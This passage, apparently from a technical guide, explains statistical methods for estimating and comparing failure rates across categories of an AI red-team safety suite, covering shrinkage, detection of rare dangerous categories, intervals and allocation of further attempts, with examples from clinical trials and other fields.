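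A third attempt per category would in principle distinguish these two suites, because 0.27% of categories in the running example fail all three attempts, compared with 0.18% in the alternative. But in a suite of 4,000 categories, that is about 11 categories versus 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Methods that estimate the whole distribution without assuming a shape have the same limit. In *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, Koenker and Gu (2024) fit such a model to 320 sets of nine thumbtack flicks and got a distribution with just three different rates, but they caution that a fixed number of trials identifies only a limited number of the distribution's moments. In *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data*, Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan (2025) studied how often each of 3,109 US counties voted Republican in eight presidential elections. Maximum likelihood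 put the counties into three clusters (always Democratic, always Republican and swing), while matching the estimated moments gave a much more varied distribution.

The two estimates had nearly the same first eight moments. Kania and colleagues tested both on a separate half of the counties, and most of the tests rejected the moment-matching estimate and accepted the maximum-likelihood one. The tests must have picked up small differences in those moments, since no test on eight elections can separate distributions whose first eight moments are identical.

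### Two attempts in forty categories, and in four thousand

Identification describes what infinitely many categories would show. With forty categories and two attempts in each, A depends entirely on how many categories fail twice. The expected number is

36 × 0.02² + 4 × 0.30² = 0.37

and the probability that no category fails twice is 0.9996³⁶ × 0.91⁴, or 68%. The estimated average of p² is then zero, so the estimate of A is zero or negative, and empirical Bayes gives every category the overall rate. In another 28% of repetitions, exactly one category fails twice. The estimate of A is then typically about 0.021, three times the true value. So the analyst either sees no differences between categories or greatly overestimates them.

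With K = 4,000 and the same mix of rates, about 37 categories fail twice, and the estimate of A has a standard error of about 0.0014, a fifth of A. Shrinkage estimated from the data now works reasonably well, even though K/N is still 0.5. About 36 of those 37 categories are dangerous, but the other 364 dangerous categories fail once or not at all. The suite therefore gives a good estimate of how much the rates vary but doesn't identify most of the dangerous categories.

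Tian and colleagues illustrate the same effect with coins. If someone tosses a great many coins twice each, and about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and half land one of each, nearly all the coins must be close to fair. A coin that landed heads twice is then probably close to fair too, even though it never landed tails.

A team may only want to test whether the categories differ at all. Kania and colleagues show that two attempts per category are enough for this if the number of categories keeps growing. For small n, the smallest standard deviation of the true rates that a test can reliably detect, whatever the common rate, is of order

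1 / (√n × K^(1/4))

By this formula, ten times as many attempts per category help as much as a hundred times as many categories.

When failures are rare, standard tests can find differences that may not exist. Kania and colleagues reanalysed 42 studies of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart attacks. Like a red-team suite, the studies were few and had low event rates, though each had 40 to 2,900 participants. Cochran's chi-squared test, the usual check for whether groups share the same rate, gave a p-value of nearly zero for heart attacks in the control groups, which would mean that the rates clearly differed. A version of the test corrected for bias gave 0.285, which is too high to conclude that they differed.

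The two attempts must also be independent. If they were replies to the same prompt, with a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the expected estimate of A in the running example would be

0.00706 + 0.6 × 0.0386 = 0.030

which is more than four times too high. A category with two different prompts avoids this error at no extra cost.

### Learning the distribution of rates

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, calculated how accurately anyone can learn the distribution of rates across K categories from n attempts in each. They measured error by the earth mover's distance, which for two lists of forty rates is the average gap between corresponding entries after both lists are sorted. An estimate can therefore have a small error without showing which category has which rate.

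- When n is at most of order log K, maximum likelihood has an error of order 1/n. (All logarithms here are natural.)
- For larger n, up to a limit that grows with K, the error is of order 1/√(n log K).
- The list of direct estimates has an error of order 1/√n however many categories there are, because each estimate keeps its own noise.

No method can improve on the order of maximum likelihood's error in either of the first two ranges. Tian and colleagues had already proved that for any method and any K, some distribution gives an expected error above 1/(4n), which is 12.5 percentage points at two attempts and 2.5 at ten. This limit allows for rates anywhere between 0% and 100%, so it is not very informative about a suite where most rates are low. In the running example, estimating 4.8% for every category gives an error of only 5 points.

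The formulas are more useful for comparing the benefit of adding attempts with that of adding categories. Where the error is of order 1/√(n log K), going from 40 categories to 4,000 divides the error by only 1.5, while quadrupling the number of attempts halves it.

It is doubtful whether the proof covers any number of attempts for a suite of ordinary size. It applies when n, the number of attempts per category, is between about log K and just under K^(2/9), where K is the number of categories. For forty categories, ignoring constants, the lower limit is 3.7 and the upper limit is 2.3, so no value of n qualifies. Vinayak and colleagues believe the upper limit could be close to K^(2/3), or 11.7, but have not proved it. All these limits also involve unspecified constants, so the actual values could differ.

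### When no test can find the bad categories

A safety team may care less about the whole distribution than about whether a few categories are much worse than the others. In *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Sparse Binary Regression*, Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2015) studied a version of this problem from genetics. In one study of 3,476 people, about half of the 93 genetic variants occurred in only one person, so each of those had a single yes-or-no outcome.

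In red-team terms, there are K categories with n attempts each. Ordinary categories have a failure rate of exactly one half, and exceptional ones have rates that differ from one half by at least some fixed amount. The problem is to detect whether any exceptional categories exist as K grows.

With one attempt per category, no test can detect exceptional categories better than chance if each is equally likely to always fail or never fail. A single attempt on such a category fails with probability one half, just as in an ordinary category. If the exceptional categories all differ from the ordinary rate in the same direction and there are enough of them, the total number of failures can reveal that they exist, but only because the ordinary rate is known.

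With two or more attempts per category, detection depends on how many categories are exceptional. If more than about √K are, a test can detect them once the departures are large enough. If fewer are, as with 4 out of 40, and n is far below log K, there is still no test that can detect them, however large the departures.

A category cannot fail more than n times in n attempts, so when n is small, ordinary categories can match the worst ones by chance. Suppose that 4,000 ordinary categories each fail half the time and have five attempts each. About 125 of them, give or take 11, will fail every time by chance, so ten categories that always fail would not noticeably change the total. Normally distributed measurements have no such limit, so a large enough departure is always detectable, even with one measurement per category. The theory of sparse normal means therefore does not reveal this problem.

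### The condition for rare failures

Attacks usually fail far more than half the time, and this makes a bad category easier to spot. If an ordinary category has failure rate p0, it fails n times out of n with probability p0ⁿ. Among K ordinary categories, the expected number that do so is K × p0ⁿ, which is below 1 when

n > log K / log(1/p0)

Above this value, a category that always fails begins to stand out. The table gives the value for several ordinary rates.

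| Ordinary failure rate, p0 | K = 40 | K = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If ordinary categories fail 2% of the time, two attempts per category are clearly enough for forty categories, because the expected number of ordinary categories that fail both is 0.016. Even 4,000 categories would need only three attempts each.

This requirement is much weaker than a team would normally have, because it applies to a category that always fails. A category with a 30% failure rate fails both of two attempts only 9% of the time, and finding it reliably takes about 24 attempts. If the team then flagged categories with four or more failures, it would catch each dangerous category 96% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one in about 4% of suites.

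The condition also assumes that the team knows p0. This is why the table can give a value below 1 for the running example, even though one attempt per category is only enough to estimate the mean. If p0 is unknown, two failures in forty single attempts could equally well come from forty categories that all have a 5% failure rate.

A small number of attempts per category also doesn't help identify unusually safe categories, because most ordinary ones show no failures either. A suite of forty ordinary categories, each with a 2% failure rate, would need 183 attempts per category before the expected number with no failures fell below 1.

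How the expected count compares with log K also matters for Poisson counts, which approximate failure counts when failures are rare. In *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, Arias-Castro and Wang (2015) found that the theory for normal measurements carries over when the expected count in every ordinary category is far above log K. When all the expected counts are far below log K and few categories are exceptional, a different theory applies, and a simple Bonferroni test, which looks for one category extreme enough to be surprising among K, is as good as any other test. For forty categories with a 2% failure rate, the expected count reaches log K only at 184 attempts per category. But they assume expected counts of at least 1, and a safe category with this rate has an expected count of 0.2 after ten attempts.

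Kotekal, Chhor and Gao (2024), in *Locally sharp goodness-of-fit testing in sup norm for high-dimensional counts*, cover such small counts as well. They calculate how large a departure in a single category must be for a test to detect it, again with known ordinary rates. If every ordinary category has the same small expected count μ, the necessary number of extra expected failures is of order

1 + log(eK) / log(e × log(eK) / μ)

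For ten attempts at a 2% rate, this threshold is 2.1 extra expected failures with forty categories and 2.9 with 4,000, up to a constant factor. The number of categories again has little effect. Because of the 1 in the formula, a departure must add roughly one expected failure or more, however rare ordinary failures are. A category with a 30% rate adds 0.56 expected failures in two attempts, which is practically undetectable, and 2.8 in ten, which is borderline.

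### Which methods are defensible at each number of attempts

K/N is just 1/n here, so it contains no information about the number of categories or how often they fail, and both matter. The evidence about A comes from pairs of failures in the same category, and their expected number is

K × n(n − 1)/2 × (m² + A)

At ten attempts per category, the running example has about 17 such pairs. If every failure rate were ten times lower, K/N would still be 0.1, but there would be only 0.17 pairs on average, and the estimate of A would usually be zero or negative. For finding a few bad categories, K matters mainly through its logarithm, and the base rate determines how many failures would be surprising.

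The table applies this to the running example.

| Attempts per category, n | K/N | Expected pairs of failures | Chance that no category fails twice | What the data can show | Defensible method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | The overall rate only | Report the overall rate, or shrink with a value of A from earlier tests |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 68% | The overall rate, and rarely a hint of differences | The same, with results for several values of A |
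| 3 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 36% | A very rough idea of A | Shrinkage with a prior on A based on earlier tests |
| 10 | 0.1 | 17 | under 1% | A to within about half its value, and some of the dangerous categories | Beta-binomial shrinkage, with each category's own interval beside it |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,850 | practically 0% | All the rates to within a few points, and which categories are dangerous | Direct estimates, or separating the exceptional categories and pooling the others |

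## Reporting the worst categories, checking the fit and choosing the next attempts

A team with forty estimated failure rates usually reports the worst few first, because those can delay a release. The estimates with the lowest average error are not the best for this purpose, because shrinkage pulls truly exceptional categories towards the common rate and so understates them. The highest of forty direct estimates, by contrast, is usually high partly by luck, so it overstates its category's failure rate.

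In the running example with ten attempts per category, the category with the most failures is one of the four dangerous ones more than 99% of the time. It has 4.5 failures on average, so its direct estimate averages 45%, although no true rate exceeds 30%. Beta-binomial shrinkage lowers this average to 31%, which is almost exactly right. But shrinkage gives too low an estimate for a dangerous category chosen before testing. Such a category has three failures on average, so its direct estimate averages the correct 30%, and shrinkage lowers that to 21%.

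Shrinking towards a common rate can change the order of the categories only when they have different numbers of attempts, so with equal numbers it can't help find the worst one. Suppose one category has one failure in two attempts and another has 14 in 40. Their direct estimates are 50% and 35%, but after beta-binomial shrinkage they are 17% and 31%, which reverses the order. This reversal is sensible because a category with a failure rate of only 2% still has at least one failure in two attempts 4% of the time. A suite with many small categories will therefore contain a few that have low failure rates but happened to fail in testing.

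### Limiting how far an estimate can move

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has a simulation of what shrinkage does to an outlier. 

Nine of the simulation's ten true means lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, the James–Stein estimator lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the first nine means, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

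Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, describe a compromise called limited translation. The analyst shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate more than a fixed distance from the direct estimate. For a category above the common rate,

limited estimate = max(shrunken estimate, x_k / n_k − D × standard error)

and the same rule applies in the other direction below it. D = 0 gives the direct estimates, and a very large D gives full shrinkage.

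Their example is the same 18 baseball players. With full shrinkage, the expected squared error for a single player could be as high as 4.60 times that of the direct estimate. Capping the shrinkage at 0.68 standard errors lowered this to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the overall reduction in squared error. Efron and Morris had included Roberto Clemente because he was known to be an exceptional hitter. He hit 40.0% early in the season and 34.6% afterwards. Full shrinkage predicted 29.0% and the capped version 35.1%. But the largest error was for Munson, who started badly and recovered, and the cap increased it from 1.08 to 1.49 standard errors.

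For failure rates, the standard error in the cap should be the pooled one, √(m(1 − m)/n), because the plug-in version is zero for any category with no failures. The pooled standard error is 6.8 percentage points in the running example. With D = 1, the cap leaves the estimates after zero, one or two failures unchanged, but raises the estimate after three from 21% to 23% and the estimate after five from 34% to 43%. The average squared error is 0.0028, compared with 0.0025 for full shrinkage and 0.0039 for direct estimates, so the cap loses about a quarter of the reduction in error that full shrinkage achieves.

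The cap doesn't improve accuracy overall in this suite, since full shrinkage already lowers the error for a 30% category. It protects against error in categories that are worse than the prior leads the team to expect. For a category with a 60% failure rate, the expected squared error is 0.028 with the cap and 0.048 without it. An L1 penalty has a built-in cap. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that soft-thresholded estimates have limited translation, and for failure counts the limit is λ / n_k. With λ = 1.8 and ten attempts, the limit is 18 percentage points, which is too loose to protect much.

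### The probability that a rate exceeds a limit

Many release decisions depend on whether a failure rate is above some limit, not on its exact value. Luettgau and colleagues argue for decision criteria based on probabilities, using the example of a 25% safety threshold on a benchmark. Few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky, and a point estimate doesn't help in such cases.

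A Bayesian model provides the probability directly. Under the beta prior, the distribution of p_k after x failures in ten attempts is a beta distribution with parameters 0.26 + x and 15.21 − x, and the probability of exceeding the limit is the area above it. Under the two-group prior, every limit between 2% and 30% gives the same answer, namely the probability that the category is dangerous. After two failures this is

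0.1 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ / (0.1 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ + 0.9 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸) = 63%

| Failures in ten attempts | Beta prior, rate above 10% | Beta prior, rate above 20% | Two-group prior, either limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 65% | 24% | 63% |
| 3 | 87% | 49% | 97% |

The two priors have the same mean and variance, yet they can lead to different decisions. Suppose that missing a category above the limit would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The team should then act whenever the probability that a category is above the limit exceeds 10%. With a limit of 10%, the team should act after a single failure under the beta prior, where this probability is 31%, but not under the two-group prior, where it is 7%. After two or three failures, the team should act under both priors at either limit.

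Exceedance probabilities also distinguish categories with similar estimates. Two failures in two attempts give a beta-binomial estimate of 30%, close to the 31% for 14 failures in 40. But the probability that the true rate is above 50% is about 12% for the first category and under 1% for the second. A team worried about extreme rates should test the first category again.

### Naming the worst subgroup in clinical trials

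Clinical trials raise the same problem when a drug works overall but may fail in some group of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared several shrinkage methods on simulated trials with known true effects. One set of simulations had 1,000 patients per trial and 247 events such as disease progression. Ten variables divided the patients into 25 overlapping subgroups, each containing between 15% and 80% of the patients.

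In the most relevant scenario, the drug lowered the rate of events relative to the comparison treatment in every subgroup except one, where the rates were equal (a hazard ratio of 1). That subgroup had the worst unshrunk estimate in 51% of 1,000 simulated trials. With a model of all the subgroups together, it had the worst estimate in 62% of trials under a normal prior and 65% under a version of the horseshoe. With models that took one variable at a time and used normal priors, the figure was between 63% and 67%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the advantage of shrinkage is much clearer than the difference between the priors.

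Although identification improved, the horseshoe's estimate for that subgroup was inaccurate. The estimated hazard ratio was typically around 0.8, as if the drug prevented a fifth of the events. The 95% intervals contained the true value in only 73% to 81% of trials, depending on the prior's settings, compared with 95% for the unshrunk intervals. The horseshoe did better than the unshrunk estimates for whichever subgroup ranked worst in a given trial. The unshrunk estimates overstated that subgroup's hazard ratio by about a third, and their intervals contained the true value in 81% of trials. The horseshoe estimates had little bias, and their intervals contained the true value in 89% to 92% of trials.

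The contrast between a subgroup fixed in advance and one picked from the results should carry over to safety categories, since the running example shows it too. The better ranking carries over only in part, because simple shrinkage doesn't change the order of categories that had equal numbers of attempts. A second set of simulations suggests that adjusting for other patient characteristics can improve the ranking. Unshrunk estimates identified the worst of 15 subgroups 70% of the time, one-variable models 77% to 79%, and joint horseshoe models about 90%. With adjustment for the other characteristics, the one-variable models reached 87% to 89%. A red team that used different attack methods in different categories could gain in the same way by adjusting for method. Wolbers and colleagues simulated continuous and time-to-event outcomes, but they expect their main conclusions to hold for yes-or-no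 outcomes as well.

### Intervals after shrinkage

The middle 95% of the beta distribution for p_k is an obvious interval to report next to a shrunken estimate. After no failures in ten attempts, it runs from almost 0% to 11%, while the exact interval extends to 31%. In the running example, these shorter intervals contain the true rate 97% of the time on average over the forty categories, but only 85% of the time for each dangerous category. Nearly all the intervals that miss are too low, because a dangerous category with one failure gets an upper limit of about 25%. In almost half of exercises, the interval for at least one of the four dangerous categories misses the true rate.

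The average coverage would also be wrong if the prior were badly wrong. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that for normal measurements, 95% intervals that assume normally distributed true values can have an average coverage of only 74%. The worst cases involve very strong shrinkage. If the weight on the data is at least 0.3, average coverage falls by less than five percentage points.

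Their own intervals avoid this assumption. They have the form

shrunken estimate ± χ × w_k × σ_k

where σ_k is the standard error of the direct estimate and w_k its weight. The analyst chooses χ as follows:

1. Express the bias of each shrunken estimate in units of its own standard error, w_k σ_k. Call this b_k. The interval then misses the true value with probability Φ(−χ − b_k) + Φ(−χ + b_k).
2. Nobody knows the individual b_k, but the average of their squares is σ² / A when all the standard errors are equal, and the data provide an estimate of A.
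3. Among all possible distributions of b_k with that average square, find the one that gives the highest average probability of a miss. The recommended version also fixes the average fourth power, which makes the interval shorter.
4. Set χ so that even this worst case misses only 5% of the time.

Coverage is still guaranteed only on average across categories. Armstrong and colleagues explain that this weaker requirement makes short intervals possible. An interval with 95% coverage in each category can be at most about 15% shorter, on average, than the ordinary unshrunk one. Coverage is too low in the categories furthest from the value the analyst shrinks towards, and the analyst can't reliably identify those categories from the data.

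Fogliato and colleagues used these intervals to estimate language models' accuracy by topic. The intervals were on average 20% narrower than Wilson's, and on most datasets they covered the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. They warned that people who overlook that the guarantee holds only on average could draw unsupported conclusions about particular groups. The normal approximation behind the formula is also poor with ten attempts and low failure rates.

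The next table shows how often three kinds of 95% interval contain the true rate in the running example. The beta-binomial interval uses the true mean and between-category variance.

| 95% interval | A dangerous category named in advance | The category with the most failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 92% | 82% |
| Exact | 99% | 95% |
| Beta-binomial | 85% | 99% |

If a release decision depends on one category named in advance, such as pathogens, the team should use the exact interval from that category's own attempts, because good average coverage does not ensure good coverage for that category. If the interval is too wide, the team should run more attempts.

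Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, study intervals for a group singled out because its result was the most extreme. In their example, a county tests a sample of pupils to find an underperforming school. The superintendent may be satisfied if the interval is right 95% of the time on average across whichever schools are identified. The staff of one school would want it to be right 95% of the time when their school is identified. For normal measurements, Hoff and Tokdar prove that an interval that meets the staff's requirement exactly, whatever the true means, has infinite expected width. They propose empirical Bayes intervals that meet it approximately over a plausible range of means but are wider than intervals with only the average guarantee.

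Failure rates lie between 0% and 100%, so the theorem does not apply literally. Unlike a county working from last year's test scores, a red team can also run fresh attempts on the selected category. An exact interval based only on those attempts is valid in the ordinary sense, because they played no part in the selection.

### Checking the fit

Before testing, the team can check its method without any attempts on the model. It simulates suites with its own K and n_k, applies the whole analysis to each, and compares the results with the true rates used in the simulation. It should try several sets of true rates, including one where all categories are alike and one with a single very bad category. A method fails if its average error is higher than that of the direct estimates, as happens with the plug-in variance. Results from larger studies are a poor substitute for this simulation. Armstrong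 and colleagues simulated at least 100 units, and even then average coverage fell to 88% in the worst case with ten skewed observations per unit.

The team can then hold out some attempts and predict them from the others. In the baseball example, where the rest of the season served as the held-out data, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave better predictions for 15 of the 18 players. A red team has to split its own attempts, again keeping all versions of one prompt together. If the shrunken rates predict the held-out failures no better than the direct estimates, the shrinkage isn't helping. If the categories with the highest estimates keep failing more often than predicted, the shrinkage is too strong. In the running example, categories with three failures in ten go on to fail 29% of the time, but the beta-binomial estimate is 21%. A suite has only about one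 such category, so the team may not see this pattern until it has tested several versions of the model.

After fitting a model to all the data, the team should compare the predicted and observed numbers of categories with zero, one, two and more failures. The last column of this table shows an invented result close to the average for the running example.

| Failures in ten attempts | One common rate | Beta-binomial | Two-group | Observed |
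|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 29 |
| 1 | 12.3 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

A model with a single rate for all categories fits badly because it predicts too few categories with no failures and too few with three or more. The other two models both fit well, and forty categories are too few to show which is better. This check therefore can't determine whether a category with one failure in ten attempts has a 31% or a 7% chance of exceeding the 10% limit.

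Repeated attempts on the same prompt allow a similar comparison. If a category fails 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, two attempts on the same prompt should both fail 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, both should fail 6.4% of the time. If double failures are more common than they would be under the model, the effective number of attempts is lower than the model implies and all its intervals are too narrow.

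Finally, the team should repeat the analysis with other priors and values of λ. Wolbers and colleagues did this for a lymphoma trial in which one subgroup had only 40 events. The unshrunk hazard ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm. The shrunken values ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model and prior, so they all suggested a benefit, but its size varied. In a safety suite, the team should check whether any decision changes with the prior or λ. A category with two failures in ten attempts separates from the common rate at λ = 1.0 but not at 1.8, and the probability that its failure rate exceeds 20% is 24% or 63%, depending on the prior. The report should call such a category undecided and give both probabilities.

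### Choosing the next attempts

If the aim is a low average error, more attempts should go to the categories with the most uncertain rates. Under the beta-binomial model, m_k further attempts are expected to reduce the variance of the distribution for p_k to

current variance × (n_k + α + β) / (n_k + α + β + m_k)

For a fixed total of new attempts, the best allocation makes n_k + α + β + m_k proportional to the square root of the current variance, and gives nothing to categories already above that level. Suppose the team has 200 more attempts after the invented result in the table, where the two worst categories had three and five failures. The rule gives about 13 attempts to each category with one failure, 22 to each with two, 29 to the one with three and 36 to the one with five, while the 29 with no failures get none. This lowers the expected average squared error from 0.0025 to 0.0015.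 Giving every category five more attempts would lower it to 0.0019.

To find the single worst category, the team could use Thompson sampling, which gives each category a share of the next batch equal to the probability that it is the worst. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) tested this method in simulations based on 17 Facebook experiments that compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message. Shrinkage made the estimates worse for some of the most extreme versions. Yet by the end, sampling based on shrunken estimates typically chose the best version 5% to 10% more often than sampling based on direct estimates. Early on, it was often less likely to choose the best version because it spread its attempts over several good ones.

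Merging small categories gives more attempts for each rate, but it can mask a high failure rate. For example, combining one category that fails 30% of the time with three that fail 2% of the time gives a rate of 9%, which would pass a limit of 10%. A merger is reasonable if the team decides on it before seeing the results, for instance because two categories cover nearly the same requests and share the same safety training. A team that decides afterwards could hide a bad category among good ones, even unintentionally.

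### Allocating 200 further attempts

Now suppose the team wants to know which categories have a failure rate above 10%. Under the beta prior, the category with five failures has a 99% probability of exceeding that limit, so more attempts there would hardly affect the decision. The undecided categories are the seven with one failure, the two with two failures and the one with three. Giving each of these ten categories 20 new attempts uses all 200 and puts them where they can change a decision. The expected average squared error is then 0.0017, slightly worse than the best possible 0.0015.

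For a category with one failure in its first ten attempts, the beta prior gives a 31% probability that its failure rate exceeds the limit. If none of the twenty new attempts fails, the probability falls to 4%. If six fail, which is the average for a dangerous category, it rises to 96%. The team could also use only the new attempts and flag any category with at least three failures in twenty. This rule would flag a dangerous category 96% of the time and a safe one 0.7% of the time.

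However, allocating attempts according to earlier results biases the direct estimates. If the team always retests categories with one to three failures and then pools all their attempts, the direct estimates for safe categories average 0.9% instead of 2%. Safe categories with a few early failures get twenty more attempts, which dilute those failures, while those with none stay at zero. The estimates for dangerous categories average 33% instead of 30%, since those with four or more early failures are never retested. The raw share of failures among all attempts also rises to about 6%, above the mean rate of 4.8%, because dangerous categories are more likely to be retested.

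Estimates from the fresh attempts alone do not have this bias. The beta-binomial formula can also use all the attempts without correcting for the allocation rule, because that rule depended only on outcomes already in the counts. But the team should then estimate α and β by maximum likelihood from the full counts, or keep the values from the original 400 attempts, because simple averages of the pooled direct estimates would bias the common rate.

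This allocation leaves out the 29 clean categories. The expected number of them with a failure rate above 10% is about one under the beta prior and 0.1 under the two-group prior. If a release depends on one of these categories, that category needs its own attempts regardless of the allocation rule. It would take 49 more attempts without a failure to bring the one-sided 95% limit on its failure rate below 5%, and 62 to bring the whole exact interval below 5%.
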